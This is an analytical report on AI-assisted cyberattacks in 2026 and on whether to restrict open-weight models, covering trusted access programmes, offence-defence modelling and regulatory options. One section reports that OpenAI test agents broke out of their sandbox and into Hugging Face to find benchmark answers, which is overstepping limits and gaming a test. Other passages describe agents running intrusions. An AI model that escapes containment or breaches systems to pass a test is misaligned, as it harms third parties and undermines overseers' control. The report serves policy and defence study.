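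The framework is also as hard to recall as a set of weights. Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October because of the abuse, but copies still circulate, along with modified versions and a commercial edition. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes attackers using one of the modified versions to steal cloud credentials. It also reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX control pages. Only about 10% of these also ran another common attack tool, so many may belong to legitimate testers.

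The ConnectWise attackers may not have needed a model for some of their work. The security company Huntress noticed that they went through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and took this as a sign of "a script working from a target list". Attackers have used such scripts for decades.

People usually made the decisions that required knowledge of the target. At the Thai finance ministry, the operator was already inside the network before the agent started and had prepared a list of likely passwords based on the ministry's department names. The agent ran standard checks, read the results and chose what to check next. The recovered files contain no evidence that it found a new vulnerability.

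An attack on universities in East Asia in September 2026 shows that agents can sometimes do more than speed up an attack. The operator gave agents called Cairn a list of university addresses and told them to gain control of the servers. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and took about 11 minutes to go from mapping the program to exploiting the flaw, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*. But they also spent about 16 hours on one database without gaining control of it, and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server without success. The account of Amazon's investigation does not identify the model, so it is unclear whether the agents used an open-weight one.

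Researchers disagree about how much skill attackers still need. The FBI says that ARTEX allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on several targets at once. Rohit Nambiar, one of the Google researchers who studied ARTEX, described the activity he saw as the work of unsophisticated hackers trying things out. He also told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. But Vapor Panda was a capable group before it used AI. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* describes an attacker who used both DeepSeek and Claude to plan break-ins through FortiGate firewalls, and concludes that AI improves efficiency but does not replace technical skill. Both views may be right, since a beginner with an agent can now break into a badly protected organisation, while an experienced group can attack many more organisations than before.

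### What threat reports miss

When an attacker hosts the model, the developer has no logs to search, so investigators usually have to wait for the attacker to make a mistake. In the Thai case, the operator left the agent's logs on a web server that anyone could browse. Amazon learned about the Cairn attacks because the attackers left their server open to the internet without a password, and CyCraft found its screenshots on a public shared drive. The known cases may therefore come disproportionately from careless attackers.

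Investigators can't learn much about the model from the victim's computers either. Kaspersky notes that these computers receive the same commands a human attacker would send. Investigators may notice that the commands arrive unusually fast, but speed alone can't show whether they came from DeepSeek or Claude.

Suppose investigators learn of half of all attacks that use closed models but only a tenth of those that use self-hosted ones. If the public record contained 80 closed-model cases and 20 self-hosted ones, there would actually have been 160 attacks with closed models and 200 with self-hosted ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so most attacks may not involve closed models even though most documented cases do.

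Reports of attacks also pick up errors when one source repeats another. In July 2026, AI agents broke into at least 85 user accounts on government systems and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Financial Times identified the victim as Taiwan. The Israeli security company Dream, which discovered the attack, could not determine which model the agents used, according to Tom's Hardware's 2026 report. Dream said up to eight agents worked at the same time, on two open-source frameworks. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) described this as an attack by "eight open-source AI models". A reader could easily count the case as evidence against open weights, although the model may have been closed.

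The FBI's alert has a similar problem. It says the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but Microsoft said only that the group had tried to sign in to that many. Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 by 16 October and found successful ones at more than 300 by the next day.

Even the attackers' own records of their targets need checking. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon's decoys captured the working memory of ARTEX agents, including the names of hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them.

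Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products. CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda campaign included installing the type of software it sells, so it has a reason to make the threat sound serious. It also signed the industry letter against restricting open-weight models, which gives it a reason to play down the role of DeepSeek's published weights. But it named DeepSeek and said that one model remained unidentified, which makes the account somewhat more credible. Outsiders can't check the count of about 140 victims, because CrowdStrike has not named most of the organisations.

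## Do defenders need open-weight models as capable as those of attackers?

Defenders can gain a lot from a capable model they run themselves, as Hugging Face found after a break-in in July 2026. The model it used, however, was weaker than the ones that attacked it. For finding unknown flaws, where capability matters most, early access to a closed model can help defenders more than a public release. But many defenders don't get this access.

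### The argument, step by step

The industry letter of July 2026 made the defenders' argument prominent. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers will have capable AI models.
2. Defenders need comparable models to "detect, simulate, and respond" to threats, in the words of the letter on Microsoft's website.
3. Closed models don't reliably meet this need.
4. So open-weight models should stay available.

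The intrusions of 2026 leave little doubt about the first premise, that attackers have capable models. They would have some even if nobody published any weights, since they have misused closed models too.

Even if defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and closed models often don't meet their needs, publishing a model makes people safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, or if attackers would soon get an equally capable model anyway. The signatories point out that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, but a public release also lets many attackers look for the same vulnerabilities.

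### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to turn software vulnerabilities into working exploits. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in its public products to measure the most they could do.

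The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests, though they also read some records of search queries.

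Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, had revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals. It could have done so sooner, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system had not raised the severity of the alerts as it should have, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was running.

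To work out what the intruders had done, staff first sent the logs to frontier models through commercial APIs, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that one of these models was Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. He added that the process was slower and more expensive.

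Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. Analysis agents built on the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of days, and that neither the attackers' data nor the credentials left its systems.

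### What the case does and doesn't show

Some accounts exaggerated GLM-5.2's role. Mint's headline credited a Chinese model with stopping OpenAI's AI, but according to Hugging Face's written account, the company's monitoring system detected the attack and GLM-5.2 was used for analysis. Jernite did say that the model helped the company contain the attack quickly. This is plausible, because a company must know which credentials an intruder has taken to be sure it has cancelled them all.

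The case shows that a model's refusals can leave a defender without help during an emergency. It also shows why a defender might want to run a model privately. The records of a break-in can contain working passwords and keys, and sending them to another company creates a further risk.

Hugging Face's experience does not show that publishing weights is the only way to solve the problem of refusals. By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted the company to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions. If Hugging Face had joined a month earlier, an OpenAI model might well have analysed the logs, although the data would still have left Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

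Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, writing on X that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. His company's business depends on open models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks concluded that American developers should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty.

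Others wanted better-targeted safeguards. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that American developers should control who gets which capabilities instead of applying the same refusals to everyone. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the underlying problem an "asymmetric disadvantage" because safeguards restrict legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description, but the attackers were closed models with reduced refusals, so a limit on open weights would not have stopped them.

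Whether a restriction would have hurt Hugging Face depends on the kind of restriction. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have stopped it from using GLM-5.2, but a testing rule for only the most capable models might not have, since GLM-5.2 was some months behind the frontier.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns them not to assume their tools will work on real attack data. It adds that the main lessons, such as isolating anything that executes code and limiting what each credential can do, are older than AI.

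### How capable does a defender's model have to be?

GLM-5.2 lagged behind the best closed models, yet it could reconstruct an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model. Analysing an attack is often easier than carrying it out, because the attacker has to discover a way into the network, while the investigator has a record of the steps that worked. For this kind of task, a defender needs a capable model, but it doesn't have to match the attacker's.

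Finding unknown flaws is different, because a defender with a weaker model may miss what an attacker can find. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, since the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched version 150 more thoroughly. Schneier, a security expert, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

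If capability does matter this much, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones weakens the defenders' argument. Open-weight models can put defenders level with attackers who also use them, but not with an attacker who has stolen a leading closed model or gained access to one by deception. A defender who has to match the best attackers therefore needs a closed model and its developer's permission to do the work.

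### Trusted access

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for this purpose. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in free use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access by June, including power, healthcare and communications companies.

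OpenAI launched its programme, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop described it as more open than Anthropic's, though still carefully gated. In August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue for common defensive work and Red for approved attacks on an organisation's own systems. On 6 October, Anthropic opened its own three-tier Cyber Verification Program to applications from security teams.

| Programme | Who can get in | What they get | Main limits |
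|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (rules of November 2026) | Approved organisations, and individuals who pass identity checks | Fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis and incident response | OpenAI's newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red (rules of November 2026) | Approved organisations | Models specialised for hacking, and fewer refusals from the newest general models | Individuals can't apply |
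| Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | About 50 organisations at first, later about 200 | Mythos models for finding and fixing flaws | Anthropic chose the members |
| Cyber Verification Program (expanded in October 2026) | Security teams that apply and qualify | Anthropic's most capable models with less filtering | Access depends on the tier |

The difference between Blue and Red is large for some tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0%. Blue turns off the filters around the model, but the model still refuses many requests because of its training. The test covered attacks rather than investigation, so it provides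 little evidence about how Blue would handle logs like Hugging Face's. But the results do mean that a defender who wants to simulate a serious attack needs Red.

### Who gets left out

Under the rules OpenAI published in November, individuals, including independent researchers, can apply for Blue with a paid subscription, proof of identity and a physical security key, but they can't apply for Red. Members may use Daybreak only for internal work, so a security company that wants to build the models into a product has to go through a separate partner programme. Membership also doesn't automatically stop OpenAI from retaining a customer's data, which could rule out Daybreak for an organisation that isn't allowed to share its records.

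Daybreak also covers only a small share of the organisations that need defending. It had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), while one American information-sharing group for state and local bodies serves thousands of them. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and others with few resources.

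Defenders don't have to apply for access to open-weight models, but some still can't run them. Hugging Face had the machines and specialists to run GLM-5.2 at short notice, whereas a small water company probably has neither. The water company may get more help from a subsidised service, or from a security product that another company has built on an open-weight model. Companies can build such products without anyone's approval, so open weights can benefit even customers who never download them.

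Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Governments can also cut off access. Red Hot Cyber reported that on 12 June Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for every Glasswing partner after the US government restricted its distribution. A defender who had downloaded the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could not have lost it partway through a job.

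Closed models became easier to access and cheaper during 2026. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through its code-scanning product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Mythos Preview cost Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens once their free credits ran out, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8.

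### What early access has achieved

Anthropic reported on 22 May that, in about the first month of Project Glasswing, participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those categories. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that about 91% were real vulnerabilities and that 62% were high or critical.

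Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source software, who had fixed 75. In June, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that the company would not release details. Anthropic had said the count was low partly because most of the reports were recent, it withholds details until users have had time to update, and it may have missed some repairs. It had also acknowledged a shortage of people to make repairs. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

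Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI said in June that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed. Both figures come from the companies that sell the models, and neither measures how many attacks the repairs prevented. Still, they suggest that finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the work.

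### What happens when both sides get better tools

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked a related question about what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They argued that rising investment may favour attackers at first and defenders later, and gave the search for software vulnerabilities as one example.

Suppose attackers and defenders search independently, each has the same chance, *p*, of finding any flaw, and defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which is a share of *p*(1 − *p*). If both sides find 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 9% of them. This rises to 25% when both find half, then falls back to 9% when both find 90%. Equal improvement therefore makes software less safe until both sides find half the flaws, and safer after that.

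Attackers and defenders may both have to find nearly all of a program's flaws before it is safe, because an attacker often needs only one. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 90% of them, attackers would still have about nine that defenders missed. The chance that attackers have at least one falls to about half only when both sides find 99.3%.

Unequal tools matter even more. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders find 50%, attackers can use 45% of them. If the two sides swap tools, attackers can use only 5%.

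In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier argued that defenders had more to gain from automation because attackers already benefited from the speed of computers, while defence still depended heavily on people. Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson were less optimistic in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022). They modelled several kinds of attack mathematically and found that better vulnerability discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit-writing helped attackers more than automatic patch-writing helped defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either.

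These views are compatible if Schneier is describing what defenders could do with AI, and Lohn and Jackson are describing what happens while organisations are slow to install patches. Lohn later concluded, in a 2025 review of the arguments, that cyber conflict is too varied for one answer about whether AI favours attack or defence.

### The value of a head start

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws, attackers can use each one as soon as they have the model, and defenders can patch 20 a day. If both sides get the model on the same day, patching takes 50 days and the average flaw stays open for 25 days. That is 25,000 flaw-days of exposure, where a flaw-day is one flaw open to attack for one day.

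If defenders get the model 30 days earlier, they patch 600 flaws before attackers start. The other 400 take 20 more days to patch and stay open for an average of ten days. That makes 4,000 flaw-days of exposure, 84% less than without the head start.

In general, with *N* flaws, *r* patches a day and a head start of *h* days, the exposure is (*N* − *rh*)² / 2*r* flaw-days, as long as the head start is too short for defenders to patch everything. Because of the square, the earliest days of the head start reduce exposure most. The first ten days save 9,000 flaw-days, and the last ten save 5,000.

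This favours giving defenders a model before anyone publishes its weights, because publication lets attackers and defenders start at the same time. But it also shows why defenders worry about restrictions. If defenders get a comparable model 30 days after attackers do, all 1,000 flaws stay open for those 30 days, and the total rises to 55,000. A rule that kept a model from law-abiding companies but not from criminals could have this effect.

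Real organisations would benefit less from a head start than the example suggests, partly because some systems never get patched. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 flaws are in old equipment that nobody updates. Over the year after attackers get the model, those 200 flaws contribute 73,000 flaw-days no matter when defenders start. The total for that year is 89,000 flaw-days if both sides start together and 74,000 if defenders start 30 days early, so the head start removes only about 17% of the exposure. Replacing the old equipment or disconnecting it from the internet would help far more.

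Early access also has to reach the people who do the patching. Suppose half of the flaws belong to organisations outside the programme, and each half gets ten patches a day. The organisations with early access have 2,000 flaw-days of exposure and the others have 12,500. The total of 14,500 is 42% lower than without a head start, but attackers can concentrate on the organisations that started late. Those organisations may be worse off than if nobody had a head start, because a published patch can reveal where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed.

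Exposure also depends on the number of flaws and how fast defenders patch them. If the model finds 2,000 flaws and defenders still patch 20 a day with no head start, exposure quadruples to 100,000 flaw-days. If defenders can patch 40 a day, the original 1,000 flaws produce 12,500 flaw-days without a head start, and a 30-day head start reduces that to zero. Funding open-source maintainers and faster updates could therefore help defenders as much as access to a better model.

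### Could testing settle whether a release favours attackers?

In the patching example, Amodei's objection that broad access may favour attackers applies to any model that finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. The same model could help defenders in the long run, once they have cleared the backlog of flaws and can check new code before using it. Anthropic says it hopes programmes such as Glasswing will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage.

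In his Anthropic post, Amodei wrote that rigorous testing before release should answer such questions. Testing can measure how many flaws a model finds and how often it turns them into exploits, but not how quickly a hospital installs updates or how many old machines it has. The same model might be dangerous to publish at first and fairly safe six months later, after most organisations have fixed the flaws it can find. A regulator would therefore need evidence about defenders as well as the model.

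### The older dispute over hacking tools

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish tools that attackers can also use. In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched networks for known weaknesses. Critics feared a wave of break-ins, while supporters said administrators needed to see the weaknesses in their own networks. The wave of break-ins didn't come, but many administrators left their systems unfixed. When Farmer surveyed prominent websites the following year, he found serious weaknesses in more than half.

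Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, went further by collecting working exploits in one free package. Both testers and criminals use it. Benjamin Delpy published his free tool Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers, to demonstrate a weakness, and Microsoft later strengthened Windows. But the people behind NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread around the world in 2017, also used a version of Mimikatz.

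Restricting access has not always kept tools from criminals. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, vets its customers much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Criminals obtained cracked copies anyway and used them in ransomware attacks for years. In 2023, Microsoft and Fortra went to court to shut down servers running illegal copies. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Enforcement can therefore still help after a leak, at least when the copies connect to servers that investigators can find, but a model running on a private machine may leave no such trace.

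The timing of publication has mattered too. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software while many servers were still unpatched. Other researchers objected that defenders used such code to test their systems, and pointed out that Microsoft owned GitHub. GitHub then changed its rules to allow code with both defensive and offensive uses, but kept the right to restrict it when attackers were using the site to deliver attacks.

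The history of these tools supports the claim that defenders benefit from public access, but it is an imperfect guide to AI models. A published exploit loses much of its value once people patch the flaw it uses, whereas a model that can find new flaws stays valuable for longer, to attackers and to defenders trying to find the same flaws first.

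## Would restricting open weights prevent attacks?

A restriction prevents an attack only if it keeps a model from someone who can't do the same damage with another one. A restriction in one country would probably prevent few attacks, because attackers could use foreign models or copies already in circulation. A rule binding every major developer could prevent many more, but only those that require a model nobody has published yet.

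### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction point out that nobody can undo a release. If a government holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, the developer can publish it a few months later, but allowing the release of a dangerous model is a permanent mistake. They therefore argue that developers should have to show that a capable model is safe before publishing it.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can reliably monitor its use. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's. Less skilled users can use altered copies that the others share, so releasing a model good enough to enable a serious attack gives that capability at once to everyone who can afford to run it.

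The lack of a catastrophe so far does not reassure supporters of restrictions, and *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating it as evidence of safety. This warning is fair for new models, which can do things that earlier ones couldn't, but it doesn't show that a restriction would prevent attacks.

### The case against restriction

Opponents argue that a restriction would mostly affect people who aren't attackers. Existing models remain on private machines around the world. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came from Chinese companies, which an American limit on release would not bind. And someone willing to steal from a bank's customers won't be deterred by a law against using a particular model.

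The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a more qualified version of this argument in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It accepts that restricting weights makes attacks harder for less capable attackers. But it thinks restrictions do little against anyone who can train or steal a model, so closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome.

Some opponents of restrictions also want to reverse the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

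Both sides rely on the fact that copies of released weights persist. This makes a ban on DeepSeek's current models nearly pointless, and it also means a government worried about the next model has to act before its release. The dispute is therefore mainly about future models and how much each would add to what attackers can already get.

### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework in 2024 for estimating this marginal risk. It has six steps, which they applied to the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities:

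1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency would use different methods.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
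4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains. A comparison with closed models has to take account of how often their safeguards fail.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk. Google, for example, was already using language models to explain what malicious files do.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

On the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for vulnerabilities with an open model. This was one reason they judged the marginal risk to be low at the time. They said malware needed a separate analysis.

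Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable because open models had made it much easier for people without expertise to create images of a particular victim, this had already caused harm, and good defences were hard to find. The framework therefore doesn't automatically favour open release.

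It isn't a complete guide to whether a developer should release a model, though, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Applying the framework to newer models

The 2024 judgement about vulnerabilities is now out of date. GLM-5.3 has built working exploits for Firefox, and investigators have tied large intrusions to DeepSeek. These cases show that open-weight models can help attackers, but not how much they add, because attackers have run similar campaigns with Claude, a closed model. It is also less certain now that defenders will have better tools than attackers. Some defenders get early access to the best closed models, but others find that closed models refuse to help them.

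In 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines applied a similar approach to two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. These versions performed about as well as other open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

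Outside testers were involved, which makes this assessment more credible than a purely internal review. But the company compared Inkling with other open-weight models, so its conclusion depends on what other developers had already released. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the existing risk was acceptable, or how well hospitals and small businesses could defend themselves.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates marginal risk in nine scenarios, from phishing to espionage. For each, it compares the estimated risk if attackers got no significant benefit from AI with the risk if all of them used it fully. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, so it can't show how much one open-weight release contributes.

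No published assessment appears to apply all six steps to cyberattacks using a leading open-weight model from 2026. Government testers have measured what several of these models can do, which helps with the fourth step, but not how many attackers would fail without the models.

### How small steps can add up to a large risk

Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by no more than 5% over the models already public. If fifteen releases in a row each add 5%, the regulator approves them all, and expected harm more than doubles (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). A regulator that instead measured each release against the original level and capped the total rise at 50% would stop the ninth.

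The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines, a world without modern AI and one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release only against the previous one.

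A developer could truthfully report that releasing a model adds little risk when the overall risk is already high. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b illustrates this problem, although the figures concern biology rather than hacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model and about level with other open-weight models. The release added little by this measure, but the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

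The same reasoning can weaken the safeguards on closed models. Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify a deployment partly by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that companies can't easily judge a rival's model or its safeguards, and that one company's lapse could lead many others to lower their standards at once. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for endangering people's lives.

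The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk against it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says increases in risk should be stated as absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A fixed limit on total risk can also lead regulators to block releases for little benefit. Once the limit is reached, blocking a model that is no better than one already public would prevent almost no attacks, because attackers could use the existing model. Regulators therefore need both comparisons. Comparing a model with existing ones shows what they would gain by blocking its release, and comparing total risk with a fixed baseline shows whether the overall danger has grown too large. If it has, they can strengthen defences or block the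 next model that improves on those already public.

### How many attacks would a rule prevent?

The same restriction could be nearly useless or fairly effective, depending on how many attacks use the models it covers and how many of those attackers can switch to another model. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 AI-assisted attacks and 40 use open-weight models. A country restricts its own developers, and ten of the 40 attacks use models the rule covers. In two of those ten, the attacker can't switch to another model, so the rule prevents two of the 100 attacks.

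Now suppose all the major suppliers join, so that all 40 attacks are within reach, and half of the attackers can't switch. The rule prevents 20. In general:

attacks prevented = total attacks × share using open weights × share within the rule's reach × share unable to switch

| Who restricts | Open-weight attacks within reach | Attackers who can't switch | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 10 of 40 | One fifth | 2 |
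| One country | 10 of 40 | Half | 5 |
| All major suppliers | 40 of 40 | One fifth | 8 |
| All major suppliers | 40 of 40 | Half | 20 |

Wider reach multiplies the result by four, while making it harder for attackers to switch models multiplies it by two and a half, so reach is the more important assumption here. The two are linked because attackers find it harder to switch when other countries restrict similar models too, so the final row is more realistic than the third.

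But the final row assumes that the rule covers every open-weight model attackers use, including those already public, which no future rule could do. If 30 of the 40 attackers can manage with existing copies, only ten attacks depend on new releases. Even if every supplier follows the rule and half of those ten attackers can't switch, the rule prevents five attacks, not 20. This number could grow over time as defenders fix the flaws that older models can find and attackers come to need newer models.

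Nobody knows what share of attacks restricting open weights would prevent. The ARTEX campaigns suggest that many attackers don't need the newest model and can easily switch to another. But stronger safeguards on closed models would make a restriction on open weights more effective, because attackers would have fewer good alternatives.

Attacks also differ in how much harm they do, so preventing two that would have shut down hospitals could matter more than preventing 20 others. A rule can also cause harm by taking tools away from defenders. If the one-country rule in the first row allowed three extra attacks to succeed, there would be one more successful attack than without the rule. The international rule would still prevent a net 17 attacks with the same side effect.

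An international rule would be hard to negotiate, because a country that stayed out could attract the customers others lost. But it would only have to bind the few companies that can train a leading model, not the many people who download one. China's participation would matter most, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Amodei, who wants testing to be global, suggested in his Anthropic post that China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. That shared interest is weaker for hacking, because China's own state-linked groups do it.

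### Release bans and export licences

A release ban has to take effect before publication and cover every developer that could offer an equivalent model. It may be enforceable then, because one identifiable company usually holds the weights. Mishcon de Reya argues that controlling access to computing power is the only realistically enforceable option, since software can be copied at almost no cost. The firm is right about published weights but overlooks the period before release.

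Requiring an export licence for a model posted on the public internet works much like banning its release. A licence requirement could do more than a release ban to stop a company from privately sending weights to a foreign customer. Neither measure affects models that foreign developers train themselves. Controls on chips might slow those developers down, but they would affect closed models as well as open ones and do nothing about models that already exist.

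The blogger Scott Alexander opposes spending political effort on an early ban. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that criminals will cause billions of dollars in damage with open-weight models and that governments will then ban them. He thinks society can wait for damage to serve as a warning when the threat is hacking, but not when it is a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take over.

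If governments banned open weights only after an attack, the model used in it would still be in circulation. The ban could keep attackers from getting a better model, but recovery would depend on defenders repairing their systems. Waiting to impose a ban is therefore more reasonable if the first wave of attacks is limited and most of the exploited flaws are quick to fix.

### Testing above a capability threshold

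Mandatory testing needs a trigger, a reliable test, and a regulator with the power to act on the result. A trigger based on the computing power used in initial training could miss gains from later training, such as those of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, recommend testing again whenever a developer materially changes a model's training data, its later training, the tools it can use, or how it is released.

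The test also has to measure what a skilled attacker could make the model do after retraining it. Tse and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the danger. Models that exceed the best closed ones would face the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while those well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation.

The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026) argues that domestic rules that penalise openness would give closed systems an advantage and leave leadership in open models to other countries. It adds that open-weight models are not inherently less secure, because anyone can examine them.

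A rule can avoid the most obvious form of this problem by testing open and closed models alike. But an open-weight model would still fail the test at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and this difference is justified only to the extent that monitoring and account bans make closed models safer.

Brookings' point about scrutiny is less relevant to attacks. Outsiders who examine a model can find flaws that might harm its users, but their scrutiny doesn't stop a criminal from using the model to look for flaws in somebody else's software.

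### Bans on use

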